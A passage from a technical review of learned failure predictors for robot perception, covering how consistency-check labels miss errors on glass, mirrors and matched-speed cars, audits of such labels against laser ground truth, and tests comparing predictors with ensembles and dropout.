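For t = 0.01, the threshold on d should be about 0.03 where g is 0.02, and about 0.11 where g is 0.10. Only t = 0.5 needs no correction, but that setting is rarely safe because the robot waits until failure is more likely than success.

### Why the labels cannot reveal their own sensitivity

If s and f were known for each input, software could undo the damage with

e(x) = (d(x) − f(x)) / (s(x) − f(x))

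For glass this gives (0.032 − 0.02) / (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.40, the true error rate. But someone who assumed the check works as well on glass as on puddles would divide by 0.88 instead and get 0.014. Both answers fit the labels perfectly. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, make the general point that if any example can have any propensity, a missing label may equally well mean a low propensity or a low chance of being positive.

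They also show how to train when the propensity is known. Each labelled example counts 1/s times as a positive, because it stands for all the similar examples that got no label, and 1 − 1/s times as a negative. With s = 0.05, one caught error on glass counts as 20 errors, and a weight of −19 removes the 19 missed errors from the negatives. The weighting is correct on average, but catching a few more or fewer errors by chance can change the result a lot. A false alarm on glass would also count 20 times.

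Estimating the propensity from the same data requires an extra assumption. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both s and e follow logistic curves, a particular S-shaped function of the input features, with different parameters. There is little reason to expect this to hold for raw images. Bekker and colleagues instead assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features that determine the error, so the data fall into groups, each with a constant propensity. For a depth camera, the groups might be materials. The component's errors would then depend on material, texture and lighting, but the check's sensitivity would depend only on material.

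Each group still needs a reference from which to estimate s. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) uses a condition called local certainty, which requires some region of the inputs where every example is positive. For example, if the component always fails on dark glass, the share of "failed" labels there equals s for glass in general. But the software would first have to identify which patches show glass, and a robot that can recognise glass has already solved most of the problem. *PUe* (2026) also reports that existing methods can assign a propensity near 1 to every labelled example and near 0 to every unlabelled one, which merely repeats the labels. It is safer to estimate s by comparing a sample of the labels with independent ground truth.

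### Two errors that geometry hides

Geometry can make s close to zero however good the cameras are. A flat mirror is the clearest case. Suppose two cameras, 10 cm apart and with a focal length of 500 pixels, face a mirror 3 metres away, and a chair stands 1 metre in front of the mirror. The chair's reflected light reaches the cameras exactly as if it came from a second chair 1 metre behind the mirror, 4 metres from the cameras. The image of this virtual chair shifts by 500 × 0.1 / 4 = 12.5 pixels between the two views, while a mark on the mirror's surface would shift by 16.7 pixels. The stereo system therefore reports a depth of 4 metres, which is 1 metre beyond the mirror's surface.

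Moving the robot does not expose the error because the virtual chair stays in one place, so even the 10-degree rule of Mostegel and colleagues does not help.

Work on three-dimensional reconstruction confirms this. *NeRFs are Mirror Detectors* (Van Holland, Weinmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural radiance fields treat a reflection as a separate scene behind a window. *Reflect3r* (2025) uses this effect to reconstruct a scene from a single photograph, treating the mirror as a second camera. The virtual position can also be the right answer for some purposes. *EfficientDepth* (2025) deliberately estimates the depth of reflected objects because that depth correctly predicts how the scene will look from a new position. For the same reason, a check based on predicting new views favours the virtual chair.

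The effect is strong enough to teach a network the wrong depth. Self-supervised depth networks learn from video without any measured distances. During training, software uses the estimated depth and the camera's motion to redraw one frame from the viewpoint of another, and penalises differences in colour. *3D Distillation* (Shi, Dikov and colleagues, 2023) explains that on a shiny table, a wrong depth gives the smallest penalty. A lamp's reflection matches best at the depth of the lamp's mirror image, far below the surface, so the network learns to predict a hole there. A consistency check that used the same penalty would label the hole reliable.

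Some real mirrors are easier to detect than this. Van Holland and colleagues found that an ordinary radiance field reproduces mirrors less sharply than the rest of a scene, and they use the remaining errors to locate the mirrors. The errors probably arise because the field has to place the virtual room in the same space as whatever is really behind the wall. A robot that sees only one side of the wall would get less of this evidence.

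Other checks can find reflections. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Robust to Reflective Surface Leveraged by Triplet Mining*, compare images redrawn for two different viewpoints. An ordinary nearby surface shifts between them, so the colours at a given pixel usually differ. The reflection of a distant lamp hardly shifts, so an unusually small difference suggests a reflection. A blank wall could presumably be mistaken for a reflection, since shifting it also changes the colours very little.

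*GIFT* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene instead of the viewpoint. It keeps a camera fixed in front of a mirror or a transparent object, changes what the mirror reflects or what stands behind the object, and trains depth models to give the same depth each time. If the estimated depth of a mirror changes when someone moves a chair, the model must have been measuring the reflected chair. On a separate benchmark, this training reduced the error on mirrors and transparent surfaces by 38 percent for Depth Anything V2 and 18 percent for another large model, with mixed results for a third. Requiring agreement was not enough even here, because a model that outputs the same depth everywhere would also meet that requirement. *GIFT* therefore also requires the new model to match the original one outside the mirror. The method needs staged scenes, so a robot could not apply it to ordinary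 logs.

A robot's own body can provide evidence too. *Depth360* (2021) uses the robot's footprint and path to correct depth estimates on reflective floors, because there must have been a floor wherever the robot has driven. This would expose a hole wrongly detected in shiny tile, but it provides no evidence about places the robot has never touched.

The other case involves movement. Suppose a car with a camera follows 20 metres behind another car at the same speed. The tail light of the car in front is 1 metre to the side of the camera's axis, and the focal length is 700 pixels, so the light appears 700 × 1/20 = 35 pixels from the image centre. When both cars move forward 1 metre, the light stays at 35 pixels. Software that assumes a still world predicts that a light 20 metres away will move to 700 × 1/19 = 36.8 pixels, but that an infinitely distant light will stay at 35, as it does in the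 video. *Depth Prediction Without the Sensors* (2018) points out that infinite depth reduces the reprojection error almost to zero, so training favours it over the correct distance.

The ambiguity also arises when the two speeds differ. If the car in front drives at half the camera's speed, each metre of camera motion closes the gap by only half a metre. On a straight road, the images are the same as those of a stationary car twice as large and twice as far away, at 40 metres. A longer recording does not resolve the ambiguity if the ratio of the speeds stays the same. *Depth Prediction Without the Sensors* therefore adds constraints on how large objects of a given kind can be.

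*Semantically-Guided Representation Learning for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth* (2020) finds the same errors by checking predictions against the road surface. In the example, with a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the point where a tyre touches the ground appears about 52 pixels below the horizon. If that point were 200 metres away, it would be 15 metres below the camera, far below the road. The method trains a network, removes the video sequences in which the network places too many pixels below the road, and trains again. *LiDARTouch* (2021) instead uses a cheap lidar with only a few beams, and measures the share of cars ahead whose distance a network catastrophically overestimates.

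A stereo pair avoids this difficulty because it takes both images at the same moment, so the car cannot move between them. With cameras 50 cm apart, the tail light shifts by 17.5 pixels between the images, while an infinitely distant light would not shift. Stereo can detect the matched-speed error this way, but it makes the mirror error too. The sensitivity s therefore depends on the component, the check and the situation together, not on the surface or object alone.

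### Four causes of a blind spot

One reason a predictor may fail to warn is that the check that labels its training data has low sensitivity. Such a check labels many dangerous inputs "reliable", and the predictor becomes confidently wrong about them. The usual measures of model uncertainty do not reveal this error. If a network learns from thousands of glass patches that all carry the same label, its outputs will probably agree closely even when dropout switches off random units. Only a different check, or a person, can correct these labels.

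A blind spot can also arise because the input contains no sign of the error. The stereo predictors by Rabiee and Biswas read only the left image. Suppose that mud covers part of the right lens in 2 percent of frames and raises the error rate in those frames from 1 to 80 percent, while the left image looks normal. Even with perfect labels, the best possible output for a normal-looking left image is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.026. This is correct on average but far too low when there is mud and too high when there isn't. Giving the predictor the right image as well could solve the problem. Similarly, a single photograph shows the matched-speed car but not its speed, so a predictor could at best learn that cars ahead are risky in general.

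If the robot has never collected the relevant inputs, the formula for d(x) does not apply, and the predictor's output depends on which training images the new one resembles. Rabiee and Biswas argue that self-labelling keeps such cases to a minimum, because robots gather data easily wherever they work. This is an advantage over hand labelling, but it requires a check that works in all those places. Acting on the predictions can also narrow the data. A robot that avoids every shiny corridor after a few wrong labels there will not collect the examples that could correct the predictor.

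Finally, the software may discard inputs that the robot has collected. The lidar test and the uncertainty limit in *IV-SLAM* both do this, and depth training has similar filters. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) ignores pixels that look the same from one frame to the next. This removes parts of the scene with little texture, as well as cars moving at the camera's speed, which would otherwise teach the network to predict infinite depth. The filter is sensible for training a depth network, but a failure predictor trained with it would get no labels for the cars that are hardest for the component. The recordings still exist, so another method can label them later without more driving.

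Discarding an input does less harm than mislabelling it. A predictor trained without glass may still treat it as unfamiliar or generalize from similar surfaces, but one trained on false labels learns that glass is safe.

### Generalising from caught errors to missed ones

The formula describes a predictor that can learn a separate answer for every kind of input. Real networks have limited data and give similar answers for inputs that look alike. So even if the inconsistency check catches only some errors of a given kind, the predictor can recognise the rest by their appearance. This is the best reply to the argument that a predictor must miss the same errors as its labels.

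Suppose some glass doors are dirty, and the dirt lets the reference detect the door but does not help the component. Let s be 0.90 for dirty glass and 0.05 for clean glass, with e = 0.40 for both. Then d is 0.372 for dirty glass and 0.032 for clean glass. If the network can't tell the two apart, it learns their average. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.202, seven times the value for plain floor. If only a tenth of the glass is dirty, the average is 0.066, still more than twice the value for the floor. In both cases the predictor warns about clean glass, although the check caught hardly any errors there.

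This works only while the network treats clean and dirty glass alike. Dirt is visible, and every clean patch falsely labelled "reliable" trains the network to distinguish the two. A larger network with more data can learn the distinction, and its output for clean glass then falls back towards 0.032. Better training can therefore make the predictor worse at predicting the errors that the check misses.

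The reply is strongest when the image does not show whether the check will succeed. Suppose the detector misses a parked car in one frame. The check labels the miss if the detector finds the car in neighbouring frames, and the first image alone gives little indication of whether it will. Caught and uncaught errors then look alike, so s is roughly constant across them, which is the condition for a correct ranking. The reply is weaker for an unusual vehicle that the detector never finds. The vehicle's appearance determines both the error and the missing label, so the predictor has no caught examples of that vehicle to learn from. It might still recognise the vehicle if it resembles others that the detector finds only some of the time.

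The theory of positive-unlabelled learning supports this in general terms. Bekker and colleagues require the sensitivity to depend on fewer features than the error does, and they expect both to change smoothly between similar inputs. Smoothness lets well-labelled groups compensate for poorly labelled ones. This assumption is reasonable for dirt that builds up gradually on glass, but less so for a change of material, where the sensitivity can drop abruptly although the images look much the same. Software can help by withholding the label "reliable" wherever the check is known to be weak, as Mostegel and colleagues do for pixels without enough support from other views. The network then isn't trained on false labels that would lead it to treat clean glass differently from dirty glass.

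Depth estimation is a practical example. The bright reflection on a table moves as the camera moves, so other views often show the same part of the table without it. Shi and colleagues therefore combined a network's depth estimates from many views into one surface, and used that surface as the training label wherever three different networks disagreed. In their triplet-mining paper, Choi and colleagues found that this method reduced a common depth network's average error on indoor images with reflective surfaces from 18.1 to 15.6 percent of the true distance. The method needs some views in which the estimate is right, and it needs the three networks not to make the same mistake. A flat mirror has no such views, because it shows a reflection from every direction.

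## Label audits: automatic labels compared with ground truth

Estimating how many errors the consistency check missed requires comparing its labels with an independent measurement. Published audits that do this are rare. They usually give a single accuracy figure that combines missed errors with false alarms, and they cover only places where the check produced a label and the independent measurement worked.

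### Stereo labels against laser measurements

Mostegel and colleagues generated labels by comparing viewpoints, then audited them on the KITTI 2012 driving dataset, where a laser scanner provides the true depths. They tested two stereo algorithms, semi-global matching and slanted-plane smoothing, the second of which builds the scene out of small flat patches. They also labelled photographs of a fountain from the Strecha dataset, which includes a laser model of the scene.

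| Scene | Stereo algorithm | Labels that agree with the laser | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 2012 | semi-global matching | 97.3% | 47.8% |
| KITTI 2012 | slanted-plane smoothing | 95.3% | 48.6% |
| Strecha fountain | semi-global matching | 95.1% | 30.4% |

Coverage here is the share of laser-measured pixels that also received an automatic label. It varied widely on KITTI because the car hardly moved in some sequences.

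An accuracy of 97.3 percent is compatible with very different values of s and f. Suppose the stereo algorithm is wrong on 10 percent of the labelled pixels. If all the wrong labels are missed errors, s is 0.73 and f is 0, and a predictor trained on the labels would underestimate the error rate by about a quarter. If they are all false alarms, s is 1 and f is 0.03, and the predictor would overestimate the error rate. Separate counts of the two kinds of mistake would show which case applies.

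A single average also hides label errors on rare surfaces. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset of dense city streets, shows this for human labels. Annotators labelled the same surfaces twice where two survey routes overlapped, which allowed a comparison. Buildings and roads made up 85 percent of the compared points, and annotators labelled both with more than 94 percent consistency. The overall figure could therefore be high even if they labelled the rarer classes much less consistently. Glass is probably rare in a robot's recordings too. In the earlier invented example, missed errors on glass made only 0.4 percent of all labels wrong, a share small enough to fit easily within the 2.7 percent of labels that were wrong on KITTI.

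### Training on automatic labels instead of ground truth

Another way to judge the labels is to train a predictor on them and compare it with one trained on ground truth. Researchers usually score the two with a *sparsification curve*, which plots the error rate among the remaining pixels as pixels are removed from the depth map, lowest predicted confidence first. Suppose 10 percent of the depths are wrong. A perfect ranking removes all the wrong pixels first, so the curve falls to zero once 10 percent of the pixels are gone, while a random ranking leaves the curve at 10 percent. A smaller area under the curve is better, and in this example the area is about 0.005 for the perfect ranking and 0.10 for the random one.

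Mostegel and colleagues trained each of three existing confidence measures twice, once on laser ground truth from eight images and once on automatic labels from 195 sequences. The automatic labels provided about ten times as many training pixels. They also gave a smaller area in all six combinations of confidence measure and stereo algorithm, an improvement of 0.8 to 2.0 percent for semi-global matching and 4.0 to 9.9 percent for slanted-plane smoothing.

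The advantage came from the amount and variety of data. When Mostegel and colleagues made automatic labels only for the eight sequences used in the laser training, one of which had no useful camera motion, the areas were about 10 percent larger than with all 195 sequences. With that increase, automatic labels would perform clearly worse than laser labels for semi-global matching, instead of slightly better, and roughly the same for slanted-plane smoothing. They call each automatically labelled image "weaker" than a laser-labelled one, partly because it has lower coverage and partly because consistent depths can still be wrong.

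Training on the test scene also helped. On the fountain, predictors trained on automatic labels from three image pairs had areas about 2 to 24 percent smaller than those trained on accurate ground truth from indoor scenes. This is a narrow test because the training and test photographs show the same fountain, but a robot that works in one building every day is in a similar position.

Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *Self-adapting confidence estimation for stereo*, made a similar comparison with neural networks and got a different result. They trained three networks either on ground truth for 20 KITTI images or on automatic labels for 400. Their own labelling method needs only the two images and the stereo algorithm's output, and it applies three checks:

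- The software shifts the right image by the estimated amounts and tests whether this makes it look more like the left image.
- It tests whether more than half of the surrounding pixels have nearly the same shift.
- It tests whether several pixels in the left image have been matched to the same pixel in the right image.

The networks also read the stereo output, so they can judge a depth only after the stereo algorithm has run.

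On KITTI, ground truth gave the best result in all 24 combinations of network, stereo algorithm and test set. With one network and semi-global matching, for example, the area was 0.017 with ground truth, 0.024 with the labels of Mostegel and colleagues and 0.028 with the new labels. The 400 images came from only 20 sequences, compared with 195 in the 2016 experiment, and this lower variety may explain part of the difference.

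The results were more mixed on unfamiliar scenes. On ETH3D, a set of 27 stereo pairs, the new labels did better than ground truth from KITTI in 7 of 12 combinations and tied in one, while the labels of Mostegel and colleagues never did better. On Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, ground truth did better than the new labels in 10 of 12 combinations.

The new labels are also available while the robot is moving, so the network can keep learning. On a drive of 6,905 frames, continued training with an accurate stereo network reduced the area from 0.019 to 0.015, lower than the 0.017 for a network trained on ground truth from KITTI. With semi-global matching, it reduced the area from 0.072 to 0.064, still worse than the 0.061 from training on ground truth.

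The networks also ranked pixels better than the checks that had labelled them. For the least accurate stereo algorithm, ranking pixels by the third check alone gave an area of 0.165, while networks trained on its results reached 0.101 to 0.114 (lower is better). Some of this gain arises simply because the check only sorts pixels into two groups, while a network's graded output also ranks the pixels within each group. The result still fits the argument that a predictor can identify errors the checks missed because they resemble errors the checks caught.

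Mixing automatic and human labels may be a good compromise. *UniLiPs* trained a network to classify lidar points using 10 percent human labels and 90 percent automatic ones. The network's average score was about one percentage point lower than a network trained only on human labels. These labels name objects, not failures, so the result may not apply to failure predictors.

### Missed cars

Ramanagopal and colleagues checked their suspected misses against the human labels in KITTI and scored them by average precision. For a ranked list, this measures how many of the entries near the top are real misses. The raw inconsistencies are unranked, so their score is the share that are real misses. The table compares the raw inconsistencies with the ranking by the classifier, which was trained only on video-game images.

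| Detector | Tracking, raw | Tracking, filtered | Stereo, raw | Stereo, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors, and most of its inconsistencies were real misses even before filtering. The filter made much more difference for the other two.

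These scores cover only the suspected misses, so they leave out any car that the detector never finds, as Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing several detectors doesn't always expose a miss either. In a 25 mph road test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), all the models failed to detect the same object.

Another result gives a rough idea of the sensitivity. Ramanagopal and colleagues added the cars that the two checks had found to the detector's output and calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of real cars detected, r, with the share of detections that are correct. For RRC, the score rose from 84.0 to 87.5 percent. If there were no phantom cars, the score would equal 2r / (1 + r), so r would have risen from 72 to 78 percent and the checks would have recovered about a fifth of the missed cars. Phantom cars in the output would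 make this share somewhat larger.

The overlap between the two checks allows another estimate by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals that they cannot all catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two people looking for papers for a literature survey, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses it for two inspectors looking for defects. The calculation below is only an illustration, and Ramanagopal and colleagues did not make it.

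For RRC on KITTI, the tracking check reported 1,335 misses and the stereo check 1,509, with 493 on both lists. Together they found 2,351 different misses. The stereo check found 493 of the 1,335 misses on the tracking list, or 37 percent. If it also found 37 percent of all misses, the total would be

1,335 × 1,509 / 493 ≈ 4,090

and about 1,740 misses would be on neither list.

False alarms make this estimate too high. Suppose 10 percent of the entries on each list are false and no false entry appears on both lists. Removing them leaves about 1,202 and 1,358 real misses, and the estimated total falls to about 3,310.

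Correlation between the checks has the opposite effect, making the estimated total too low. The method assumes that all misses are equally easy to find and that a miss found by one check is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, if the detector finds a car in most frames, its misses of that car are probably easy for both checks to find, which increases the overlap. In the extreme case, if there were 3,000 more cars that the detector never found in any frame from either camera, none of the three counts would change and the estimate would still be 4,090. That estimate implies that the checks found 57 percent of all misses, far more than the F1 scores suggest. Both calculations are rough, but correlation would cause a difference in this direction.

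The human labels are incomplete too. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel KITTI's object-detection images. Experts who reviewed a random sample found that the original labels lacked 41.5 percent of all visible objects, including objects in regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled. For objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators strongly agreed, the missing boxes came to only 2.4 percent of the original number. If the original annotators and the detector both overlooked a car, an audit would count a correct suspected miss as a false alarm and so underestimate the accuracy of the automatic labels.

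An earlier audit by the same group measured sensitivity more directly. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, carefully relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI and found at least 18 percent of the labels missing or inaccurate. This gave them a nearly complete list of errors with which to test software that searches for label errors by comparing the original labels with an object detector's output. Even the best methods missed up to 66 percent of the errors. The software checks people's labels instead of a robot's perception, but it also relies on disagreement to find errors.

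Errors in human labels can also affect recent failure predictors for object detectors. *TRIM* (2026) labels a frame as an error if any annotated road user in a strip of road up to 50 metres ahead of the car has no detection within 3 metres. If the annotators overlooked a pedestrian that the detector also missed, the frame can get the label "no error".

### When the reference sensor is wrong

A laser or depth camera can also be wrong, whether it supplies the training labels or the ground truth for an audit. Glass is the best-documented case. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrected the depth readings in 917 indoor images that contain glass. For each pane, annotators marked at least three points on the same plane, such as points on a window frame, and software used them to calculate the depth of the glass. In 316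 of the images, the raw readings differed from the corrected depths by more than 3 percent on average over the whole image. The error on the glass itself can be much larger, since a 30 percent error on a pane that fills a tenth of the image would average out to 3 percent if the other readings were correct. In the paper's examples, the sensor had measured the background behind the glass.

Lidar has similar problems. *GRAR* (2026) describes sparse, fragmented or missing measurements on glass, even from stationary laser scanners. Glass can also reflect the laser and create ghost points where there is no object. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) explains that geometric checks can find these ghost points only if the scanner also captures the reflected object, which is often outside the field of view of a lidar on a moving robot.

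*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a camera with lidar to find glass panes and place them on the robot's map. With a panoramic camera, the system found 85 percent of the hand-annotated glass in nine scenes. Such a map could be a better reference for glass than lidar alone, because a team could use it to label depth errors that lidar would miss. The map would still omit some panes and misplace others, and the system handles only flat, nearly vertical glass.

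Thin objects cause trouble because few laser beams hit them, as *Semantic sensor fusion* (2020) reports for poles. Mostegel and colleagues left out a second Strecha scene because its laser model lacked all the handrails and bars, and this omission would have distorted their evaluation. Leaving it out was reasonable, but their audit of the fountain provides no evidence about thin objects.

Sunlight is a problem for newer depth cameras as well as the Kinect. According to *Enhancing Robotic Perception and Adaptability through Sensor Fusion and Origami-Inspired Designs* (2026), depth readings from an Intel RealSense camera in direct sunlight can differ from lidar readings by more than half a metre on polished tile or painted metal.

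Even a correct laser measurement can produce a wrong label, because the laser and the camera are in different places. Suppose a cyclist is 5 metres from the camera and hides part of a wall 20 metres away. A laser mounted higher up may still hit that part of the wall. When software projects the measurement into the camera image, it lands on the cyclist with a depth of 20 metres. If the stereo system correctly reports 5 metres, the label becomes "phantom obstacle", and the predictor learns to treat a correct detection of a cyclist as an error. Conti, Poggi and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised confidence for LiDAR depth maps and applications*, say that this happens in every combination of lidar and camera. *RePLAy* (2024) uses the positions of the two sensors to find and remove the points that the camera cannot see.

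Cleaning the ground truth can also create gaps in it. According to Conti and colleagues, the ground truth for KITTI's depth-completion benchmark was made by combining 11 consecutive laser scans and removing points that disagreed with semi-global matching, a stereo algorithm. This removes many laser errors and moving objects, but also correct laser points where the stereo algorithm was wrong. An audit of a stereo system against this ground truth would therefore miss many of the places where stereo fails.

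### Pixels without a label

Stricter filtering usually makes labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. *LOSC* (2025), which labels lidar points automatically by object class, reports this trade-off at each stage of refinement. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) collected 1.4 million stereo pairs from internet videos and discarded pairs for which a stereo network and a single-image network disagreed too much about surface directions. Like the depth-training filters described earlier, this filter may remove many of the failures.

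*Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) trains a failure predictor for a depth camera that fails on shiny floors and glass. To label a pixel, software aligns five frames using the robot's position from a separate lidar, then compares the pixel's depth with the median across those frames. A pixel gets a label only if at least three frames agree. A hole in the depth image that lasts for one frame can be labeled a failure by comparison with the other four, but a hole that lasts for all five gets no label because there is no depth to compare it with.

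A depth error that stays the same from frame to frame is worse, because the frames agree and the depth is labelled "reliable". The robot's top speed is 0.5 metres per second and the camera records 30 frames a second, so the robot moves less than 7 cm during five consecutive frames. This changes the viewing direction to a point 2 metres away by at most 2 degrees, far less than the 10 degrees that Mostegel and colleagues require. The method should work for glare that flickers as the robot moves, but probably not for a depth camera that keeps measuring the wall behind a glass door.

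An audit can measure accuracy only at pixels that have both an automatic label and ground truth. For semi-global matching on KITTI, out of every 100 pixels with a laser measurement, about 46 had a correct automatic label, 1 had a wrong one and 52 had none. The 97.3 percent accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the check would have worked on the unlabelled pixels, which include regions where the depth maps were too poor to support each other. The predictor also trains on automatic labels at pixels with no laser measurement, and nobody has checked those labels.

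A small audit of one difficult surface could be more informative than an average over a large sample. The plane-fitting method of Zheng and colleagues would give the true depth of glass without relying on a sensor's reading of the glass. Suppose a team used it to find 60 of the component's errors, each on a different pane, and the consistency check had caught none of them. If the check could detect at least 5 percent of errors on such panes, the chance of it missing all 60 would be less than 5 percent.

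## Tests on recorded and simulated data: how well failures are predicted

The simplest way to test a failure predictor is to run it on new data and count how many of the perception component's errors it flags. The result depends on what counts as an error. To identify errors, some experiments use another sensor on the same robot, some use a human driver's behaviour, and some use a simulator that provides the exact distance to everything in the scene.

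### Early tests on forest images and shiny floors

In 2016, Daftry and colleagues collected 60,000 forest images for their drone, in summer and winter and at several tree densities. They trained the predictor on 50,000 images and tested it on the other 10,000. When splitting the data, they kept continuous stretches of video together, because the stereo cameras recorded 20 images a second and a random split would have put near-copies of training images into the test set.

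The predictor was tested with three systems that estimate depth from a single camera. One tracks changes in brightness from frame to frame, one is a neural network and one is a non-linear regression. For each system, the test images were sorted by predicted reliability, the least reliable were discarded, and the average depth error was measured in the rest. This works like a sparsification curve, but discards whole images instead of pixels. The test was then repeated with the images sorted by each system's own uncertainty, averaged over the image.

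The predictor sorted images better than the brightness-based system's own uncertainty did. Its advantage was largest for the regression, an unreliable depth estimator whose uncertainty did little better than chance. Daftry and colleagues published these results only as curves, without summary numbers.

This comparison slightly favours the predictor, which had learned from 50,000 images of similar forest, while the depth systems' uncertainties had no such training. The predictor also received the motion between several frames, which can reveal a fast rotation that a single image would not show. However, its training labels recorded whether flight paths were clear, while the test measured depth error, which it had not been trained to predict. Both the labels and the test relied on the stereo rig, so the test could not reveal any error that the rig shared with the single camera.

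The 2019 test by Rabiee and Biswas used the 1.4 km of driving and roughly 6 million image patches described earlier. Training and test data came from separate drives, and both included every type of floor and ground. The predictor chose one of the four labels for each patch. Its accuracy, calculated separately for each label and then averaged, was about 90 percent. When Rabiee and Biswas discarded the 30 percent of patches on which the network's repeated runs disagreed most, the average rose to more than 96 percent. The software discarded about the same share of each label, so the improvement did not come from discarding mainly failures.

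Averaging over labels stops the many patches of clear floor from dominating the result, but the average doesn't show how many warnings are false. For example, if 2 percent of patches are failures, a predictor that flags 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the other patches would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones per 1,000 patches. A robot would also need a way to handle the discarded 30 percent, for example by slowing down.

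Rabiee and Biswas grouped the half of the predicted failures with the highest confidence by the network's internal features, to find out what the predictor had learned. One group contained reflections and glare, and the other contained dark stripes along the bottoms of walls. Both are easy to see in a single image. The method is useful for debugging, but it is unlikely to reveal errors that the stereo system and the Kinect share.

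### When a shared blind spot counts as success

The labels in the 2019 test came from the same Kinect as the training labels. If the Kinect misses an error in both sets, a predictor that also misses it gets a better score. The invented numbers for glass from the theory section show how large this effect could be. In 1,000 patches of glass, the check catches 20 of the component's 400 errors and raises 12 false alarms, so it labels 32 patches "failed" and 968 "reliable".

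A predictor that rates all 1,000 patches as reliable matches 968 labels, an accuracy of 97 percent, but misses all 400 errors. A perfect predictor would flag exactly those 400 patches. It would match the 20 "failed" labels on real errors and the 588 "reliable" labels on patches that the component got right, an accuracy of 61 percent. The test would therefore score the predictor that misses every error on glass higher than the perfect one.

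The 96 percent result still has some value. The Kinect probably measures wet asphalt and carpet well enough for the labels there to be mostly right, and recognising those failures on a new drive is a real achievement. But the figure measures how well the predictor anticipates disagreement between the two sensors, so it can't show whether the predictor inherits the Kinect's blind spots. Testing on more data labelled in the same way wouldn't show this either.

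Using agreement within a single system is riskier still. *Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) studied a mapping system in which a neural network estimates the geometry of two images and the system measures how well the two estimates agree. The agreement was 0.935 for a pair of real images taken in the dark and 0.936 for two frames of random noise. On one dark sequence, more than 95 percent of the matches that the system accepted contradicted the true camera geometry, yet it rejected no links in its map. A test that treated agreement as correctness would have recorded these matches as successes.

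When Rajule and colleagues calculated the same measure between images taken further apart, it did separate the failed runs from the working ones, at least on the runs they had used to find this pattern. The 10-degree rule of Mostegel and colleagues has a similar purpose.

### Ranking image features against their true errors

A simulator can provide test labels that do not depend on any robot's sensors. *IV-SLAM* used one in 2020 to test its predictions of which image features a mapping system can rely on. A simulated car drove more than 60 km through a virtual city in clear weather, on wet roads, and with snow and leaves on the ground. The predictor learned from consistency labels, as it would on a real robot. The test then compared its output with the true reprojection errors, calculated from the exact positions of the camera and every object.

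The test sorted the features from most to least reliable and measured the average true error in the top part of the list. Suppose five of ten features have an error of 1 pixel and the other five have an error of 5 pixels. The top half then averages 1 pixel under a perfect ranking, about 3 under a random one, and 1.8 if the predictor lets in one bad feature. In the real test, the predictor's ranking was much better than the average of 1,000 random orderings. *IV-SLAM* also presents this result as a curve.

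This is the most direct evidence here that a predictor can learn about true errors from consistency labels. If the labels had missed most of the errors or marked the wrong features, the ranking would have been close to random. The result is still an average over all features, so the predictor could do well overall and fail on a rare surface. The simulator may also have made labelling easier because it provides the exact camera pose, while a real robot has to filter out badly tracked frames using an estimate from lidar.

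Random ordering is an easy baseline to beat. Some feature matchers now give each match a confidence score, and *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026) reports that weighting reprojection errors by such a learned confidence makes mapping more accurate in poor visual conditions. A new version of the test would have to show that a separate predictor adds information beyond the matcher's own confidence.

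Rabiee and Biswas argue that a learned predictor has an advantage over hand-written rules. A rule that measures texture variety in an image can detect blur and blank walls, but it would rate the sharp corner of a moving shadow as a good feature, and they have seen such corners cause mapping to fail. Their predictor learned to rate the robot's own shadow, reflections, lens flare, pedestrians and fine textures such as asphalt as unreliable, without anyone listing these causes in advance.

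### A failure predictor compared with an ensemble

If the component is a neural network, a team can train several copies of it from different random starting points, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty instead of using a separate predictor. Monte Carlo dropout, the method of repeated runs that the 2019 predictor used to measure its own uncertainty, is a version that requires less computation. In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas compared both methods with a failure predictor, using GA-Net, a stereo network from 2019, as the component.

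They ran the comparison in simulation and counted a pixel as a failure if its depth was wrong by more than 1 metre. The ensemble had three networks and dropout used three runs. To turn their outputs into a probability of failure, Rabiee and Biswas assumed that errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, in metres:

p(failure) = 1 − erf(1 / (√2 σ))

The formula gives the probability that such an error exceeds 1 metre, where erf is the error function. This probability is about 5 percent for σ = 0.5, 32 percent for σ = 1, and 50 percent for σ = 1.5.

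The value of σ combines the spread between the networks with a constant tuned on the training data. If the three networks estimate 10, 12 and 14 metres, the spread alone gives a σ of 1.6 and a failure probability of 54 percent. If all three estimate 10 metres and the true distance is 13, the spread is zero and σ depends only on the constant. The constant is the same for every pixel, so it cannot distinguish this error from a correct estimate.

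Without the tuned constant, both methods were badly overconfident, and dropout predicted almost no failures. A team therefore can't just switch on dropout in a finished network and trust the resulting probabilities. The table shows the tuned versions. "City" is the virtual city where the training data was collected, but the test used new routes. "Neighborhood" is a virtual environment that neither the stereo network nor the predictor had seen.

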